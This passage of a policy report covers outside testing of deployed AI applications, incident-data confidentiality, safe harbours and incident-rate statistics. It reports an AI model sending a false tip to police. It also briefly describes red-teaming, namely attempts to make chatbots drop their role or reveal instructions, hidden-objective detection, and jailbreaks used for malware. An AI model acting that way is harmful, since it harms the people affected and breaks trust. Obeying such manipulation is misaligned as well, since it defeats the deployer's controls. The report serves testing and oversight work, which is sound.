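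Testers simulated unusual but innocent situations in ten cases, built a fixed set of test inputs for the specific application in nine, and tried adversarial attacks in seven. They used standard benchmarks in only five, mostly for general risks such as toxic content, because no public benchmark contains questions about a particular company's internal documents.

Testers most often used language models and human reviewers as graders, each in 13 or 14 cases (the foundation's text and table differ by one). Many had the reviewers check the models' grading.

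### Summaries of colonoscopy reports

Changi General Hospital, a large public hospital in Singapore, had built an application that reads free-text colonoscopy reports and the laboratory's reports on the tissue. A fine-tuned Claude model extracts eight key facts, such as the number and size of polyps, and recommends when the patient should have another examination, following American guidelines. The hospital hoped to use the application widely without a person checking every summary, so it needed an automatic grader it could trust. It already had a popular open-source score for summary quality and wanted to know whether another grader would work better.

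The existing kind of score has an obvious problem in medicine. It may give every claim in the source equal weight, so a summary that gets the number of polyps wrong and everything else right can still score well. According to the AI Verify Foundation's *Medical Report Summarisation* (2025), SoftServe, a consulting company, split the task in two:

1. The hospital changed its prompt slightly so that the application also listed the eight facts in a fixed format.
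2. Medical experts supplied the correct facts and recommendation for each of about 100 past reports.
3. A script compared the application's facts with the experts' facts.
4. The testers wrote the guidelines as rules in Python, which turn a set of facts into a recommendation.
5. They compared the application's recommendation with the correct one, and designed further checks for contradictions, such as a size recorded for a growth that the same summary said did not exist.

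The hospital and SoftServe kept the scores confidential, but they published some observations, including that in some cases the recommendation was right even though the application had extracted the facts wrongly. This can happen when several findings each call for the same follow-up, so missing one doesn't change the recommendation. These cases would have passed a test of the recommendation alone, but the same mistake could have given another patient the wrong follow-up date.

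The test also exposed faults in the grader. The Python rules did not cover some unusual cases, and in other cases the reasoning behind a recommendation was unclear when compared with the guidelines. Without the experts, the testers might have attributed errors in their own code to the application.

Another published finding is harder to interpret. Extracting facts one at a time, the method used to build the reference set, appeared significantly more accurate than extracting them all in a single pass, as the application did. That is plausible, but the comparison favoured the one-at-a-time method because the reference set was also the standard of correctness.

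The work took about 30 hours, which is little time for a medical product, but the sample was small for the hospital's purpose. Even with no errors in 100 reports, the rule of three would only put the application's error rate below about 3%, and a hospital that processes 10,000 reports a year could still have 300 wrong summaries. The testers thought that 100 documents could not capture the variety of real reports.

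They proposed several improvements, including having the application quote the passage behind each fact, so that a doctor can check it quickly, and having it send cases to a person when its confidence is low. Neither organisation has published which improvements the hospital adopted or whether accuracy rose.

### An assistant for money-laundering investigators

Banks' software raises alerts about suspicious customers and payments, and an investigator has to examine each one and record a decision. Tookitaki, which sells such software, built an assistant called FinMate to speed up this work. One part of FinMate summarizes each alert, and the other is a chatbot that answers the investigator's questions by calling internal tools.

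Resaro, an independent testing company, measured the summaries with precision and recall:

precision = correct facts in the summary / all facts in the summary

recall = correct facts in the summary / all facts that should be there

Suppose an alert contains ten important facts, and the summary states eight of them correctly and gets a ninth wrong. Its precision is 8/9, or 89%, and its recall is 8/10, or 80%. An investigator needs both, because an invented payment could make an innocent customer look suspicious, and a guilty customer could go free if the summary omits a payment.

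The AI Verify Foundation's *FinMate* (2025) describes 400 test summaries: 200 in English, with varying numbers of people in the alert; 100 in Mandarin; and 100 with deliberate data errors, such as typos, impossible ages or contradictory fields. Resaro also sent the chatbot 300 questions, including some requests to break the rules, for example by revealing another customer's personal information or giving tips on closing alerts automatically.

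All of this data was synthetic because no client's production data was available. The tests ran in Tookitaki's internal test environment. Resaro had to study how the database was structured before it could create realistic alerts. It also had to write its own software to extract facts from the chatbot's answers, whose format kept changing. Resaro spent about 120 hours and Tookitaki about 30. The listed computing costs were about 290 Singapore dollars, so nearly all the expense was staff time.

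Again, there are no published scores. In Resaro's *Evaluating Accuracy and Preventing Misuse in a GenAI Anti-Money Laundering Assistant*, Tookitaki's chief executive credits the work with significantly improving the company's testing practices and making the product more resilient. Resaro also says the tests confirmed that the controls against misuse were "airtight", but 300 questions can't establish that. Even if all 300 had been attempts at misuse and FinMate had refused every one, the true failure rate could still have been as high as 1%.

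Resaro observed that the same language model could pass or fail a test for invented facts depending on the prompt and the setting around it. A bank therefore can't rely on the developer's test results for the model, and has to test the product it will use.

### Lessons and obstacles

The foundation drew four lessons from the 17 cases:

- Test what matters in the particular use, and spend time at the start deciding what that is.
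- Expect to have to make the test data, since nobody has a suitable set ready.
- Look inside the application as well as at its final output.
- Use language models as graders, but design them carefully and check them against people.

The hospital's case supports the advice to look inside the system, since errors in the facts were not visible in the final recommendation. Similarly, testers of CheckMate, a fact-checking service, improved their attacks by using their knowledge of how its agent passed work from one step to the next.

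Testers in 13 of the 17 cases reported trouble finding or generating data, the most common obstacle. Five cases had slow or restricted connections to the application, and five faced confidentiality, privacy or security limits. In four cases the testers could not see enough of the application's intermediate steps, in four they needed more access to experts, and in three they had trouble repeating their results.

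Time was also short. Standard Chartered and PwC needed considerable time for risk reviews and contracts before testing could begin, according to the AI Verify Foundation's *Wealth Relationship Manager Client Engagement Mail* (2025). PwC then spent about 520 hours and the bank about 100, whereas many pairs finished in 50 to 100 hours altogether. At Changi Airport, the chatbot's platform underwent upgrades during the tests, and results from before and after such a change may describe two different products.

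The need for experts may be the hardest obstacle to remove. Experts help to choose the risks, define a good answer, label the data, check the automatic grader and interpret the results. A hospital that wants to test an application whenever its model changes would need its doctors each time, at least for the cases that are difficult for the grader. The foundation thinks organisations underestimate this work, and the hospital's difficulty in getting fresh labels for small improvements supports that view.

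Most testers ended up with a few hundred test cases, enough to find common faults but too few to find rare ones. To be 99.99% confident of catching a failure that occurs 0.01% of the time, a tester needs about 92,000 independent prompts. A guest article in the foundation's report, by a co-founder of the testing company Guardrails AI, puts the number at about 10,000, but that many would miss the failure 37% of the time (0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰). Two of the pilot's testers ran tens or hundreds of thousands of cases, but generated prompts can repeat the same few ideas, so coverage can't be judged from the number of cases alone.

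### What the pilot could establish

The pilot shows that outsiders can test a working product within a few months, sometimes for little money, but not that the testing made the products safer. The deployers were volunteers and may already have been more careful than other companies. There was no comparison group of similar products without outside testing, and nobody published measurements of errors or harm in later use.

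The organisers also chose not to ask for the test results, which probably made it easier to recruit banks and hospitals. Without the results, the foundation could collect advice on how to test but could not work out how often the applications failed or which methods found the most faults. A model was used as grader in fourteen cases, but the method's popularity is not evidence of its accuracy.

Although most of the products were already in use, the tests drew on very little evidence from that use. The foundation says live production data was "not an option during the pilot". It thinks testers could use such data once an application has been live for some time, though not every application keeps detailed enough records. The hospital's past reports were real inputs, but not records of doctors using the application.

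The organisers could have learned more from a modest follow-up in the 12 cases where a person was involved in the work and could have corrected the output. Each deployer in those cases could have counted corrections per thousand uses for a month before the test and a month after the repairs. The figures would have shown whether there was an improvement, though without a comparison group, other changes could still explain it. The foundation itself recommends watching where people overrule the system to learn what a bad output looks like.

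### The sandbox that followed

On 7 July 2025 the foundation and IMDA turned the pilot into a permanent programme, the Global AI Assurance Sandbox. It introduces deployers to testers, and the two sides agree on terms, finish the tests within three months and publish a case study. The programme does not provide a software environment, despite its name. The organisers offer guidance through a Starter Kit, voluntary testing guidelines that IMDA launched for consultation alongside the pilot's report.

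The AI Verify Foundation's *Global AI Assurance Sandbox* (2025) accepts only applications that offer the organisers something new to learn from, such as an agent, an industry or a type of risk that the pilot did not cover. Regulators may observe the tests unless a participant refuses. The results remain confidential unless the participants decide otherwise, and nobody certifies the product. The organisers planned to pay part of the testers' fees, which could help smaller companies take part.

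By May 2026 the programme had covered 30 applications from 14 sectors, according to the AI Verify Foundation's *Recap of AI Assurance Exchange, ISE and ATxSummit 2026* (2026). That total evidently includes the 17 from the pilot, since the latest group had 13 pairs. These pairs tested products such as a legal search engine, an accounting agent and a chatbot that gives children emotional support. Changi General Hospital returned with a different application, a chatbot that informs junior doctors about local guidelines on diagnosis, treatment and doses.

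One of the new cases includes a published comparison from before and after repairs, which the two pilot cases above lack. Nanyang Technological University's medical school uses a voice chatbot that plays a patient so that students can practise taking a medical history. Knovel Engineering tested the chatbot by asking it the same 29 clinical questions in warm, neutral and curt voices, in English and in Chinese. Knovel also tried to trick the chatbot into dropping its role or revealing its instructions.

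The school then made repairs and Knovel tested again. The AI Verify Foundation's *MBBS Clinical Chatbot (Voicebot)* reports that the chatbot had become better at resisting the tricks, but that the updates made its handling of languages less stable. Its transcripts could switch wrongly between English and Chinese. A tester who reran only the failed cases would have missed this new fault. Tone of voice made no difference to how the simulated patient behaved, which is a serious limitation in a product meant to teach empathy. The report gives no failure rates, so the size of the improvement is unknown.

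Testers still had trouble seeing inside applications. AIDX, another testing firm, examined a platform by ST Engineering that analyses news and other media for misinformation. AIDX compared two commercial guardrails (filters that block unsafe inputs or outputs) on the same cases. The exercise took ST Engineering 18 days and AIDX 29. The AI Verify Foundation's *AGILTrust* explains that when the platform refused a request or returned an empty analysis, AIDX could not always tell whether the model, the surrounding software or the guardrail was responsible. A log of each step would have let the two companies find the causes and decide what to repair.

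Agents add a further difficulty. The hiring company impress.ai had the firm Asenion test a system that interviews job candidates and chooses each question based on earlier answers. In *Savos featured in AI Verify Foundation's Global AI Assurance Case Studies* (2026), impress.ai acknowledges that features that worked well in production did not suit outside testing. The two teams struggled to restart conversations from the same point and to produce comparable evidence from many interviews. A deployer could avoid much of this by adding a way to save and replay conversations before inviting a tester.

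The sandbox has added more kinds of application, a published retest and a clearer account of what makes products hard to test. It has also helped prepare for a scheme to accredit testing firms, which Singapore announced in May 2026 and planned to launch by the third quarter, according to EDB's *New Singapore scheme to certify firms that test and jailbreak AI systems* (2026). Accreditation could help a hospital find a competent tester, but it would not give the public the test results. The sandbox still has no comparison group and does not routinely measure harm.

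### NIST's ARIA programme

NIST designed its programme, Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA), to find out how results change as a test gets closer to ordinary use. It announced ARIA in 2024 and began with a pilot in which the same applications went through three kinds of test:

- In model testing, assessors check whether the application can do what its makers claim.
- In red teaming, testers try to make it break its rules.
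- In field testing, people use it for a task much as they would in everyday life.

The pilot had three scenarios. One application had to discuss television series without giving away the plot, another had to plan meals for people with different needs, and the third had to give travellers accurate information about places. These tasks are harmless stand-ins for more serious ones. Keeping a plot secret, for example, resembles protecting confidential information.

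This design is attractive mainly because it lets testers compare results between levels. If an application does not reveal the secret in model testing or under attack but reveals it to ordinary users, the cause is probably something the testers didn't think to try, such as a long, friendly conversation. Singapore's pairs could not make this comparison systematically because each chose its own methods.

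In ARIA, NIST also asks the users about their experience and combines their answers with assessors' ratings of the conversations in a measure called the Contextual Robustness Index. The index is a tree, so a reader can trace a poor overall score to the judgements that caused it. This is more informative than a single number, though someone still has to decide how much each branch should count.

NIST used the pilot to develop these methods, not to decide whether any product was fit for release. The pilot's scenarios were artificial and its users knew they were in a test, so the results don't give a failure rate for a commercial chatbot. A deployer could still use the same design by giving 50 employees a real task and comparing their conversations with the fixed test set.

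### Trials supervised by regulators

The UK's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) started a programme called the AI Airlock in 2024 to study AI products that count as medical devices. The agency selected five technologies for the pilot that December and later chose seven for a second phase. Participating companies work with the agency and other specialists on questions that existing rules don't settle.

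Each pilot product was connected to a wider problem. Lenus Health's tool predicts which patients with a chronic lung disease are at risk of getting worse, which raised the question of how much explanation a doctor needs before acting on a prediction. Automedica's assistant, which answers clinical questions from published guidelines, offered a way to study made-up answers. Newton's Tree provided a system for monitoring AI in hospitals, which is directly relevant to detecting when a product has become less accurate after approval.

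The MHRA takes part in the Airlock and is also the regulator, so it can put what it learns straight into guidance, whereas the Singapore foundation has to persuade other bodies to use its findings. The MHRA has also linked this work to a national commission that it set up in 2025 to advise on rules for AI in healthcare. But the Airlock includes so few products that it is better at showing where a rule is unclear than at measuring how often medical AI fails. Taking part also does not mean that a product has been approved.

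The EU's AI Act requires every member state to run at least one regulatory sandbox, alone or jointly with others, and originally set a deadline of August 2026. In a sandbox, a company develops or tests its system under an authority's supervision for a limited time, usually before putting it on the market. The company and the authority first agree on a plan, which may include tests in real conditions.

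At the end, the authority writes an exit report on what the company did and learned. The company can use the report as evidence that it complies with the Act, and regulators must take it into account favourably. A company that follows the plan and the authority's guidance in good faith also faces no administrative fines for breaking the Act, though it remains liable for damage to others. These are stronger reasons to join than Singapore offers, because its sandbox gives no regulatory assurance.

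Spain started before the deadline, admitting 12 high-risk systems to a pilot sandbox in 2025, and used the experience to write practical guides for companies. The guides share lessons from a few participants with many others, but they mainly cover how to comply. They don't show whether the 12 systems caused fewer errors afterwards.

The Act also requires the national authorities to report every year on their sandboxes, including incidents and lessons learned, and to publish these reports or summaries of them. If the reports used the same headings, a tester in one country could learn from a failure in another. An exit report becomes public only if both the company and the authority agree, so the annual reports will have to contain enough detail for others to repeat the tests.

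## Confidentiality, legal risk and access to data

Hospitals, banks and developers that let outsiders test their systems usually keep the results confidential, often with good reason. A record detailed enough to explain a failure may also reveal a patient's illness or a company's trade secrets, or help someone sue the company that wrote it.

### What stops companies from sharing

Personal data law protects the people who appear in usage records, including people who never used the system, such as a sick relative a user describes to a chatbot. Rao and colleagues cite a warning that companies may not be able to share activity logs legally without consent. EU data protection law allows grounds other than consent, but a company must show that one applies. Deleting names may not be enough to protect users, because the times and details of an agent's actions can help an outsider identify them.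 Testers who can't see the conversations don't have the exact wording and earlier exchanges that led to a failure, so they may be unable to reproduce it.

Contracts give business customers and their clients further protection. A bank, for example, may agree to use a developer's model only if the developer shows the bank's data to nobody else. But such terms also keep testers from seeing evidence of failures in professional work, where mistakes can be especially harmful.

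Some companies delete usage records after a short time, and some business customers ask for "zero retention", meaning the developer stores none of their prompts or answers. Deletion protects users from leaks and later demands for the records, but it also prevents investigators from examining failures that people notice late. Anthropic took about ten weeks to discover that its model had sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police. A company that deleted its logs after 30 days would have had none left to examine. The EU's rules for high-risk systems will require companies to keep automatic logs for at least six months, and GovAI wants lawmakers to specify what frontier developers must preserve.

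Trade secrecy protects a company's investment in its product. According to the AI Verify Foundation, confidentiality, security and privacy constraints in the Singapore pilot limited testers' access to test data, system prompts and even the applications themselves. A tester who can't read the system prompt may see that a chatbot gives bad advice but not whether an instruction in the prompt caused it. Rao and colleagues cite an experiment in which teams had to find a model's hidden objective. Success depended heavily on access to samples of the training data, and the team without access failed.

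Some testers in Singapore also did not want to publish much about how they attack systems, which makes it harder for others to repeat their work.

Companies and governments keep descriptions of working attacks secret because publishing them could help criminals. Other testers then cannot reproduce the attacks, because a summary such as "the filter failed on encoded text" does not give enough detail. Secrecy about an ordinary software flaw can end once users have installed the fix. Secrecy about an attack on an AI model may have to last longer, because the same attack may also work on another company's model.

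Competition law protects customers from companies that collude. Rival developers that meet to discuss a dangerous fault could end up discussing prices or release dates, so their lawyers have reason to limit what the developers tell each other. As a result, testers may never learn that several companies found the same fault at about the same time.

Public-records laws, such as the US Freedom of Information Act, protect the public's right to know what its government is doing. The US act exempts confidential business information, but a company can't be certain that an agency or court will apply the exemption to a particular report. The company may therefore brief officials in person and put little in writing. Anyone who later tries to design a test from that briefing will lack a reliable record of the versions, dates and numbers.

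### The problem of candour

Suppose a company's report on a harmful chatbot update includes this sentence: "Two testers noticed the problem in March, but we released the update in April because its scores were good." A test designer can learn from it that the scores missed a problem that testers noticed, and a lawyer for an injured user can learn that the company released the update despite a warning. If the company's lawyers replace the sentence with "we identified and resolved an issue", the report becomes safer for the company but nearly useless to the test designer.

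Hoefer describes this conflict as a consequence of better reporting. A candid report may explain what failed, when the company found out and what its engineers knew at the time. These details help prevent the next incident, but they could be just as useful to a plaintiff, regulator or prosecutor.

An investigation by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, shows why companies worry. On 14 October 2026 the FTC sent Anthropic and OpenAI document demands, each more than 50 pages long. The demands cover security incidents, safeguards, marketing materials and privacy policies, according to Curi's *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (2026). The agency can investigate unfair or deceptive practices, and it uses such demands to gather evidence before possible litigation. A spokesperson confirmed that the agency was looking for possible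 consumer protection violations, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026).

Twelve days later the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. Anthropic said the investigation could lead to significant costs and changes to the design of its models (Curi, 2026, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*). OpenAI promised to "engage constructively" (Stanciuc, 2026, *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic over rogue AI safety incidents*).

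The demands for documents came five days after Anthropic disclosed the visa applications and the false police tip. The investigation had already begun in the summer, and no public evidence shows that the disclosure prompted the demands. But FTC chair Andrew Ferguson also co-chairs the Super Intelligence Force, a task force that has told developers to report incidents immediately. Companies that send it frank reports know that one of its leaders also heads an agency that could take them to court.

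The FTC can obtain documents that a company would not volunteer. But it collects them to decide whether the company broke the law, and a hospital trying to test its AI scribe will probably never see them.

### How removing details can hide a fault

Removing names, dates and places from a report makes it safer to share, but can also remove the details needed to link it to related reports.

Several hundred clinics use the same AI scribe. On Monday 2 March, its maker updates the connection between the scribe and one brand of patient-record software. A bug in the update changes "once a week" to "once a day" when the scribe records a dose. Ten clinics report errors over the next four days. The maker removes many details from the reports before sending them to a public body, because they could identify a patient who takes an unusual drug in a small town.

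| Detail | Original reports | Shared version | What testers can no longer see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | 3 to 6 March | Removed | All ten errors came just after an update |
| Clinic | Ten names and towns | Removed | Ten clinics reported once each, and not one clinic ten times |
| Clinic's software | The same brand in every case | Removed | Only clinics with this software had the problem |
| Drug | Several drugs that patients take weekly | "Medication" | The bug affected weekly doses |
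| Error | Weekly dose recorded as daily | "Wrong dose" | The scribe made the same change each time |

If the public body receives about 30 reports of wrong doses a week across all AI scribes, it will have about 390 after 13 weeks. The ten reports would make up less than 3% of these and look like unrelated mistakes. Testers might then write a general test of whether the model records doses correctly. The model would pass, because the fault is in the connection to the record software.

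With the details, the pattern is obvious. Suppose clinics with this record software normally send one such report every two weeks, so the expected number in a week is 0.5. If errors occurred independently at that rate, the chance of ten or more in one week would be

P(*X* ≥ 10) = Σₖ₌₁₀^∞ e^(−0.5) × 0.5ᵏ / *k*! ≈ 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁰

or less than one in a billion. Investigators would look for a common cause, and they would soon find the update.

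The maker could keep more of the pattern by replacing each clinic's name with a random code and each date with the number of days since the last update. It could also name the record software if enough clinics use it. The codes would help testers avoid counting an event twice when a doctor and a nurse both report it. But anyone who knew the date of the update could work out the date of each error, so this version protects patients less than removing these details entirely.

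### Using data without handing it over

Summaries of usage, such as those Anthropic makes with Clio, are easy to share and expose few people's private information, but testers cannot see individual failures in them.

A company can also let testers read the original records in a secure room or on a locked computer, then check the testers' notes before they leave. The testers can then see the exact failure and write a fictional version of it for their test. But few people can work this way at once, and showing personal data to an outsider requires a legal basis even if no copy leaves the building. Security rules may also prevent testers from bringing their usual tools. Ten testers in the Singapore pilot used their own testing platforms, which were difficult to install in the time available inside the deployers' networks. In at least two cases, the deployer gave the tester access to a staging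 environment, a copy of the application for trying out changes.

Another approach sends the test to the data:

1. The company describes the format of its records and supplies invented examples.
2. A public body writes code that looks for a particular failure, and tries it on the examples.
3. The company's staff check that the code doesn't copy private information, then run it on the real records.
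4. The company returns only the result, such as 31 failures in 200,000 conversations, after both sides have agreed on what may leave.

This method gives the public body both the number of failures and the exposure, which few other methods provide. Medical research already uses a similar method. OpenSAFELY, a platform developed at the University of Oxford, lets researchers write code using dummy data and then runs it on English patients' records, so the researchers never see the records.

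Even a count can reveal something about one person. If the code finds 31 failures among all patients and 30 when it leaves out one patient, that patient must have had a failure. Differential privacy, which Anthropic found hard to apply to Clio's written summaries, works better with counts. If each person can change the count by at most one, the company can add random noise from a Laplace distribution with scale 1/*ε*, where a smaller *ε* gives stronger privacy. The standard deviation of the noise is

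√2 / *ε*

With *ε* = 0.5, the noise added to a count has a standard deviation of about 2.8. A count of 3,000 would be accurate enough for almost any purpose, but a count of 2 would be nearly meaningless, so rare failures are the hardest to measure privately.

The code also finds only the failures that its author thought to look for. When it returns a surprising number, the author can't read the conversations to check whether the grader made a mistake. And the company could run the code on a favourable part of its records, so the public body would need someone to watch or audit the run.

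A trusted intermediary can receive sensitive information and decide what to pass on. The Frontier Model Forum does this for Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, under an agreement they signed in March 2025. The forum set up legal and technical arrangements to protect intellectual property and comply with competition law. Members may use what they receive only for listed safety and security purposes, such as designing evaluations and red-teaming exercises, so one company can test for a fault that another found.

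The forum reports that its first year led to concrete improvements in safety and security at member companies, but it describes none of them in detail. Public testing bodies do not yet take part, though the forum is exploring how to share information with governments. It warns that companies will share less if taking part exposes them to reporting duties. The forum's members would benefit from lighter duties, but the warning is reasonable, since few companies would discuss a weakness with their rivals if doing so could start a deadline for reporting it to a regulator.

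### NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System

American aviation uses an intermediary, removes identities from reports and offers a safe harbour to people who report in good faith. The system grew out of a 1974 airline crash. The investigation revealed a lack of information sharing in aviation, according to *NASA ASRS Reports*, a guide from the American pilots' association AOPA. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates the industry, started a voluntary reporting programme in April 1975. It soon decided that people would report more freely to NASA, which does not regulate them, and NASA agreed that August to run the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS).

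Pilots, air traffic controllers, cabin crew, mechanics or anyone else can report an actual or potential safety problem. The FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) describes the process:

1. The reporter completes a form, which includes an account of the event and a strip with the reporter's name and contact details.
2. NASA screens the report. It refers crimes to the Justice Department and the FAA, and accidents to the National Transportation Safety Board and the FAA. These reports keep the names.
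3. For other reports, NASA can use the strip to contact the reporter with questions. It then stamps the strip with the time, returns it as a receipt and keeps no copy.
4. NASA deletes any other information that could identify the reporter or other people in the report. NASA (2021) also removes the names of companies.
5. NASA sends urgent information to the FAA and others after removing identities, and regularly publishes what it has learned.

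The FAA promises not to seek these reports or use them in enforcement, except where they concern crimes or accidents. If it learns of a violation from another source, it can still investigate and formally find that the person broke a rule. But it will not fine the person or suspend their certificate if four conditions are met:

- The violation was inadvertent.
- It did not involve a crime, an accident or evidence that the person is unqualified or incompetent.
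- The FAA has not found the person in violation of its rules during the previous five years.
- The person sent NASA a report within 10 days of the violation, or of when they knew or should have known about it.

The returned strip proves that the person named on it reported in time. Only that person can receive this protection, so a captain can't file on behalf of a first officer. According to NASA, separate reports also provide a fuller picture of an incident (Gilbert, 2007, *NASA clarifies its Aviation Safety Reporting System*).

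The FAA says that NASA has never breached the system's confidentiality. AOPA says pilots often file reports to get the protection from penalties, which suggests that the incentive works. The incentive probably also skews the reports toward events in which a pilot may have broken a rule. The system is good at revealing hazards, but this skew means it can't show how often they occur.

A direct copy of NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System would not suit AI companies. The FAA's promise protects individuals from FAA penalties, but AI developers also fear lawsuits from users and investigations by other agencies. Testers need to know the model and version, so deleting company names would be a mistake if it meant deleting those details too. NASA can't contact reporters after returning the strip that identifies them, but investigators may need to ask questions for weeks to find the cause of an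 AI failure.

NASA's separation from the regulator may be the hardest part to copy. NIST's testing centre could receive reports because it can't punish companies, but companies may not trust it with frank ones if its officials answer to the White House.

Under the aviation rules, the 10 days can start when a person should have known about a violation, so a pilot can't gain time by failing to notice it. An AI safe harbour with the same condition would give companies a reason to monitor their systems.

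### Legal protection for sharing cyber threats

In the United States, the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 already protects companies from liability when they share signs of a cyber threat with the government or each other, provided they follow its rules and remove personal information first. The information is exempt from public-records laws, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2026), and sharing it does not break competition law. Federal, state and local authorities also can't base regulation or enforcement on what a company shares with the federal government, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act Expires* (2025).

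These protections may not last. The Act expired at the end of September 2025, and Congress has since renewed it only for short periods, most recently until 11 December 2026. Banks, utilities and other industries want Congress to extend the protections through 2035 (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*). Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the committee responsible, has blocked a long renewal because he wants it to include a provision on free speech. On 8 December the House introduced a stopgap spending bill that would extend the Act again and fund the government until 19 March (Matishak, 2026, *Major cyber info-sharing law would get a brief reprieve*).

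The uncertainty seems to have done limited damage so far. Michael Daniel, who leads an association of companies that share information about cyber threats, told Roll Call that he had not seen "too much change" in sharing, though he thought the uncertainty might have discouraged new organisations from starting (*Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate*, 2026). This is one person's impression, and the protections were in force for most of the period, so it is weak evidence of what would happen without them.

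The Act does not mention AI. Daniel believes its definitions could cover much of what AI companies need to share, but he would like Congress to add threats such as distillation attacks, in which someone copies a model's abilities by training another model on its answers. A jailbreak that attackers use to write malicious software might well qualify under the present wording, but an AI scribe's error, such as recording a weekly dose as a daily one, almost certainly would not, because it involves no attack.

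### Safe harbours and accountability

Promising to keep reports secret, or not to punish companies for what they report, could shield companies that deserve punishment. A company might report all its embarrassing failures so that courts couldn't get the evidence, making it harder for the people it harmed to prove what it knew. On the day the FTC sent its demands, a group of state attorneys general sued OpenAI, alleging that it had misled users, including children, about the safety of its chatbot. A case like this may depend on the kind of internal warnings that a candid incident report contains.

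Fear of paying damages also gives companies a reason to test their products. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) discusses a proposed framework that uses liability for severe harms as a backstop, with no blanket safe harbour. Liability matters here because the framework's public evaluator could not block a model's release.

The argument against punishment is that it reduces reporting. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems* notes that a voluntary system will not work if the prospect of fines deters reporters. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* also found that few systems try to serve both learning and accountability, because the two goals often require opposite designs. It suggests a separate system for each goal. The FAA, for example, has at least eight voluntary reporting programmes for different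 groups of aviation workers, alongside its powers to punish violations.

There is little direct evidence of how much AI companies withhold because they fear punishment. Reporting can be very complete in some circumstances. In aviation, one study estimated that the FAA's systems captured 91% of collisions between commercial aircraft and wildlife. But pilots have little reason to hide a bird strike, while an AI company may have a strong reason to hide a warning that its managers ignored.

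GovAI recommends trying out safe harbours. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, proposes protecting companies from liability that arises from taking part in a reporting scheme. It also suggests that developers could pay a deposit when they join a voluntary scheme and get it back in stages if they participate in good faith. The deposit would give a company some reason to report even when it faced no other penalty for not reporting, but someone would have to judge whether it was acting in good faith without access to everything it knew.

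The best approach is a narrow safe harbour that protects the report but not the underlying facts. A regulator could not use an honest report, filed promptly, as evidence for a fine, but it could still act on evidence from elsewhere, and injured people could still sue and ask a court for the original logs. As in aviation, the protection should exclude crimes and deliberate violations. It should also exclude failures that caused death or serious injury. Companies should receive protection only if they provide enough detail for others to build a test. The law would also need to require companies to preserve their logs, because otherwise a company could delete them and leave a protected report as the only account of what happened.

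## How well the data represent real use

Legal protection might persuade companies to report more failures, but reported failures may differ greatly from those people overlook or keep to themselves.

### From counts to rates

The number of incidents in a database depends on three things:

reported incidents = exposure × failure rate × share of failures reported

Suppose people have 10 million conversations with a chatbot in one year. It fails in one of every 100,000 conversations, or 100 times, and users report 10% of those failures, which produces 10 reports. The next year, use triples, the failure rate halves, and news coverage doubles the share of failures that users report. There are now 150 failures and 30 reports, so the number of reports has tripled even though each conversation is half as likely to fail.

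*A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in real data. US regulators recorded 537 incidents of injury or property damage involving automated vehicles in 2024 and 1,021 in 2025. The researchers estimated that these vehicles drove about 57 million miles in 2024 and 187 million in 2025. On those figures, the rate fell from about 9.4 to 5.4 incidents per million miles while the count nearly doubled.

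The 2025 mileage is a rough estimate. The researchers scaled up milestones that Waymo, the largest operator, had published, using the average of two estimates of Waymo's share of the industry, 49% and 68%. The 2025 rate would be about 4.4 with the lower share and about 7.5 with the higher one, so the rate falls either way.

Mengesha and colleagues also estimated how often chatbots respond badly when Americans seek support about suicidal thoughts or self-harm. Such conversations rose from about 4 million in 2024 to 12 million in 2025, and those with a bad response rose from 2.4 million to 4 million. The share with a bad response therefore fell from 60% to about a third. Testers need the share to compare models, while health services need the number of bad responses to plan for the consequences.

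These figures depend on OpenAI's statement that about 0.15% of its weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, a rate the researchers applied to every chatbot. They also used OpenAI's measurements of bad responses, which came from challenging conversations and so probably overstate the share in ordinary ones. The direction of the change is more credible than the amounts, but the researchers gave only a 59% probability that use had grown while harm per conversation fell.

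Counts of complaints overstate the number of events when several people report the same one. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a paper on AI insurance, gives the example of notices to online platforms under the EU's Digital Services Act. It also notes that the number of accounts a company bans partly depends on how much the company spends on finding abuse.

A failure rate can also change because people use the system differently. A chatbot might fail in 0.1% of conversations about programming and 1% of those about medicine. If medicine grows from 10% to 30% of use and programming makes up the rest, the overall failure rate rises from 0.19% to 0.37%, though the model is no worse at either subject. Such shifts do occur. Dai and colleagues cite an analysis of a Reddit forum about ChatGPT, in which posts about therapy, companionship or emotional support appeared to grow substantially after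 the release of GPT-4o in May 2024. Testers need to know the new mix of topics to reweight their results to match it.

### How incidents enter the databases

The AI Incident Database and the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor are two of the best-known public collections of AI failures. The second is run by the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries. Mengesha and colleagues describe how both collections work.

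| | AI Incident Database | OECD monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Source of cases | Contributors submit material, mostly news articles | A news service supplies groups of articles about the same event |
| Sorting | Human editors | Language models |
| What counts | Alleged harm or near harm that involves an AI system | Events in which AI led to harm, with possible future harms listed separately as hazards |
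| Size in spring 2026 | 1,460 incidents | 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards |

The OECD monitor lists about six times as many incidents, but some entries are duplicates and others come from general articles about a kind of harm. It processes articles in a rolling four-day window, so it may record an event twice if a newspaper returns to the story a week later. When Mengesha and colleagues searched it for US cases of chatbots encouraging or failing to discourage self-harm, they found 8 entries for 2024 and 77 for 2025. After they removed duplicates and general articles, one individual case remained for 2024 and three for 2025.

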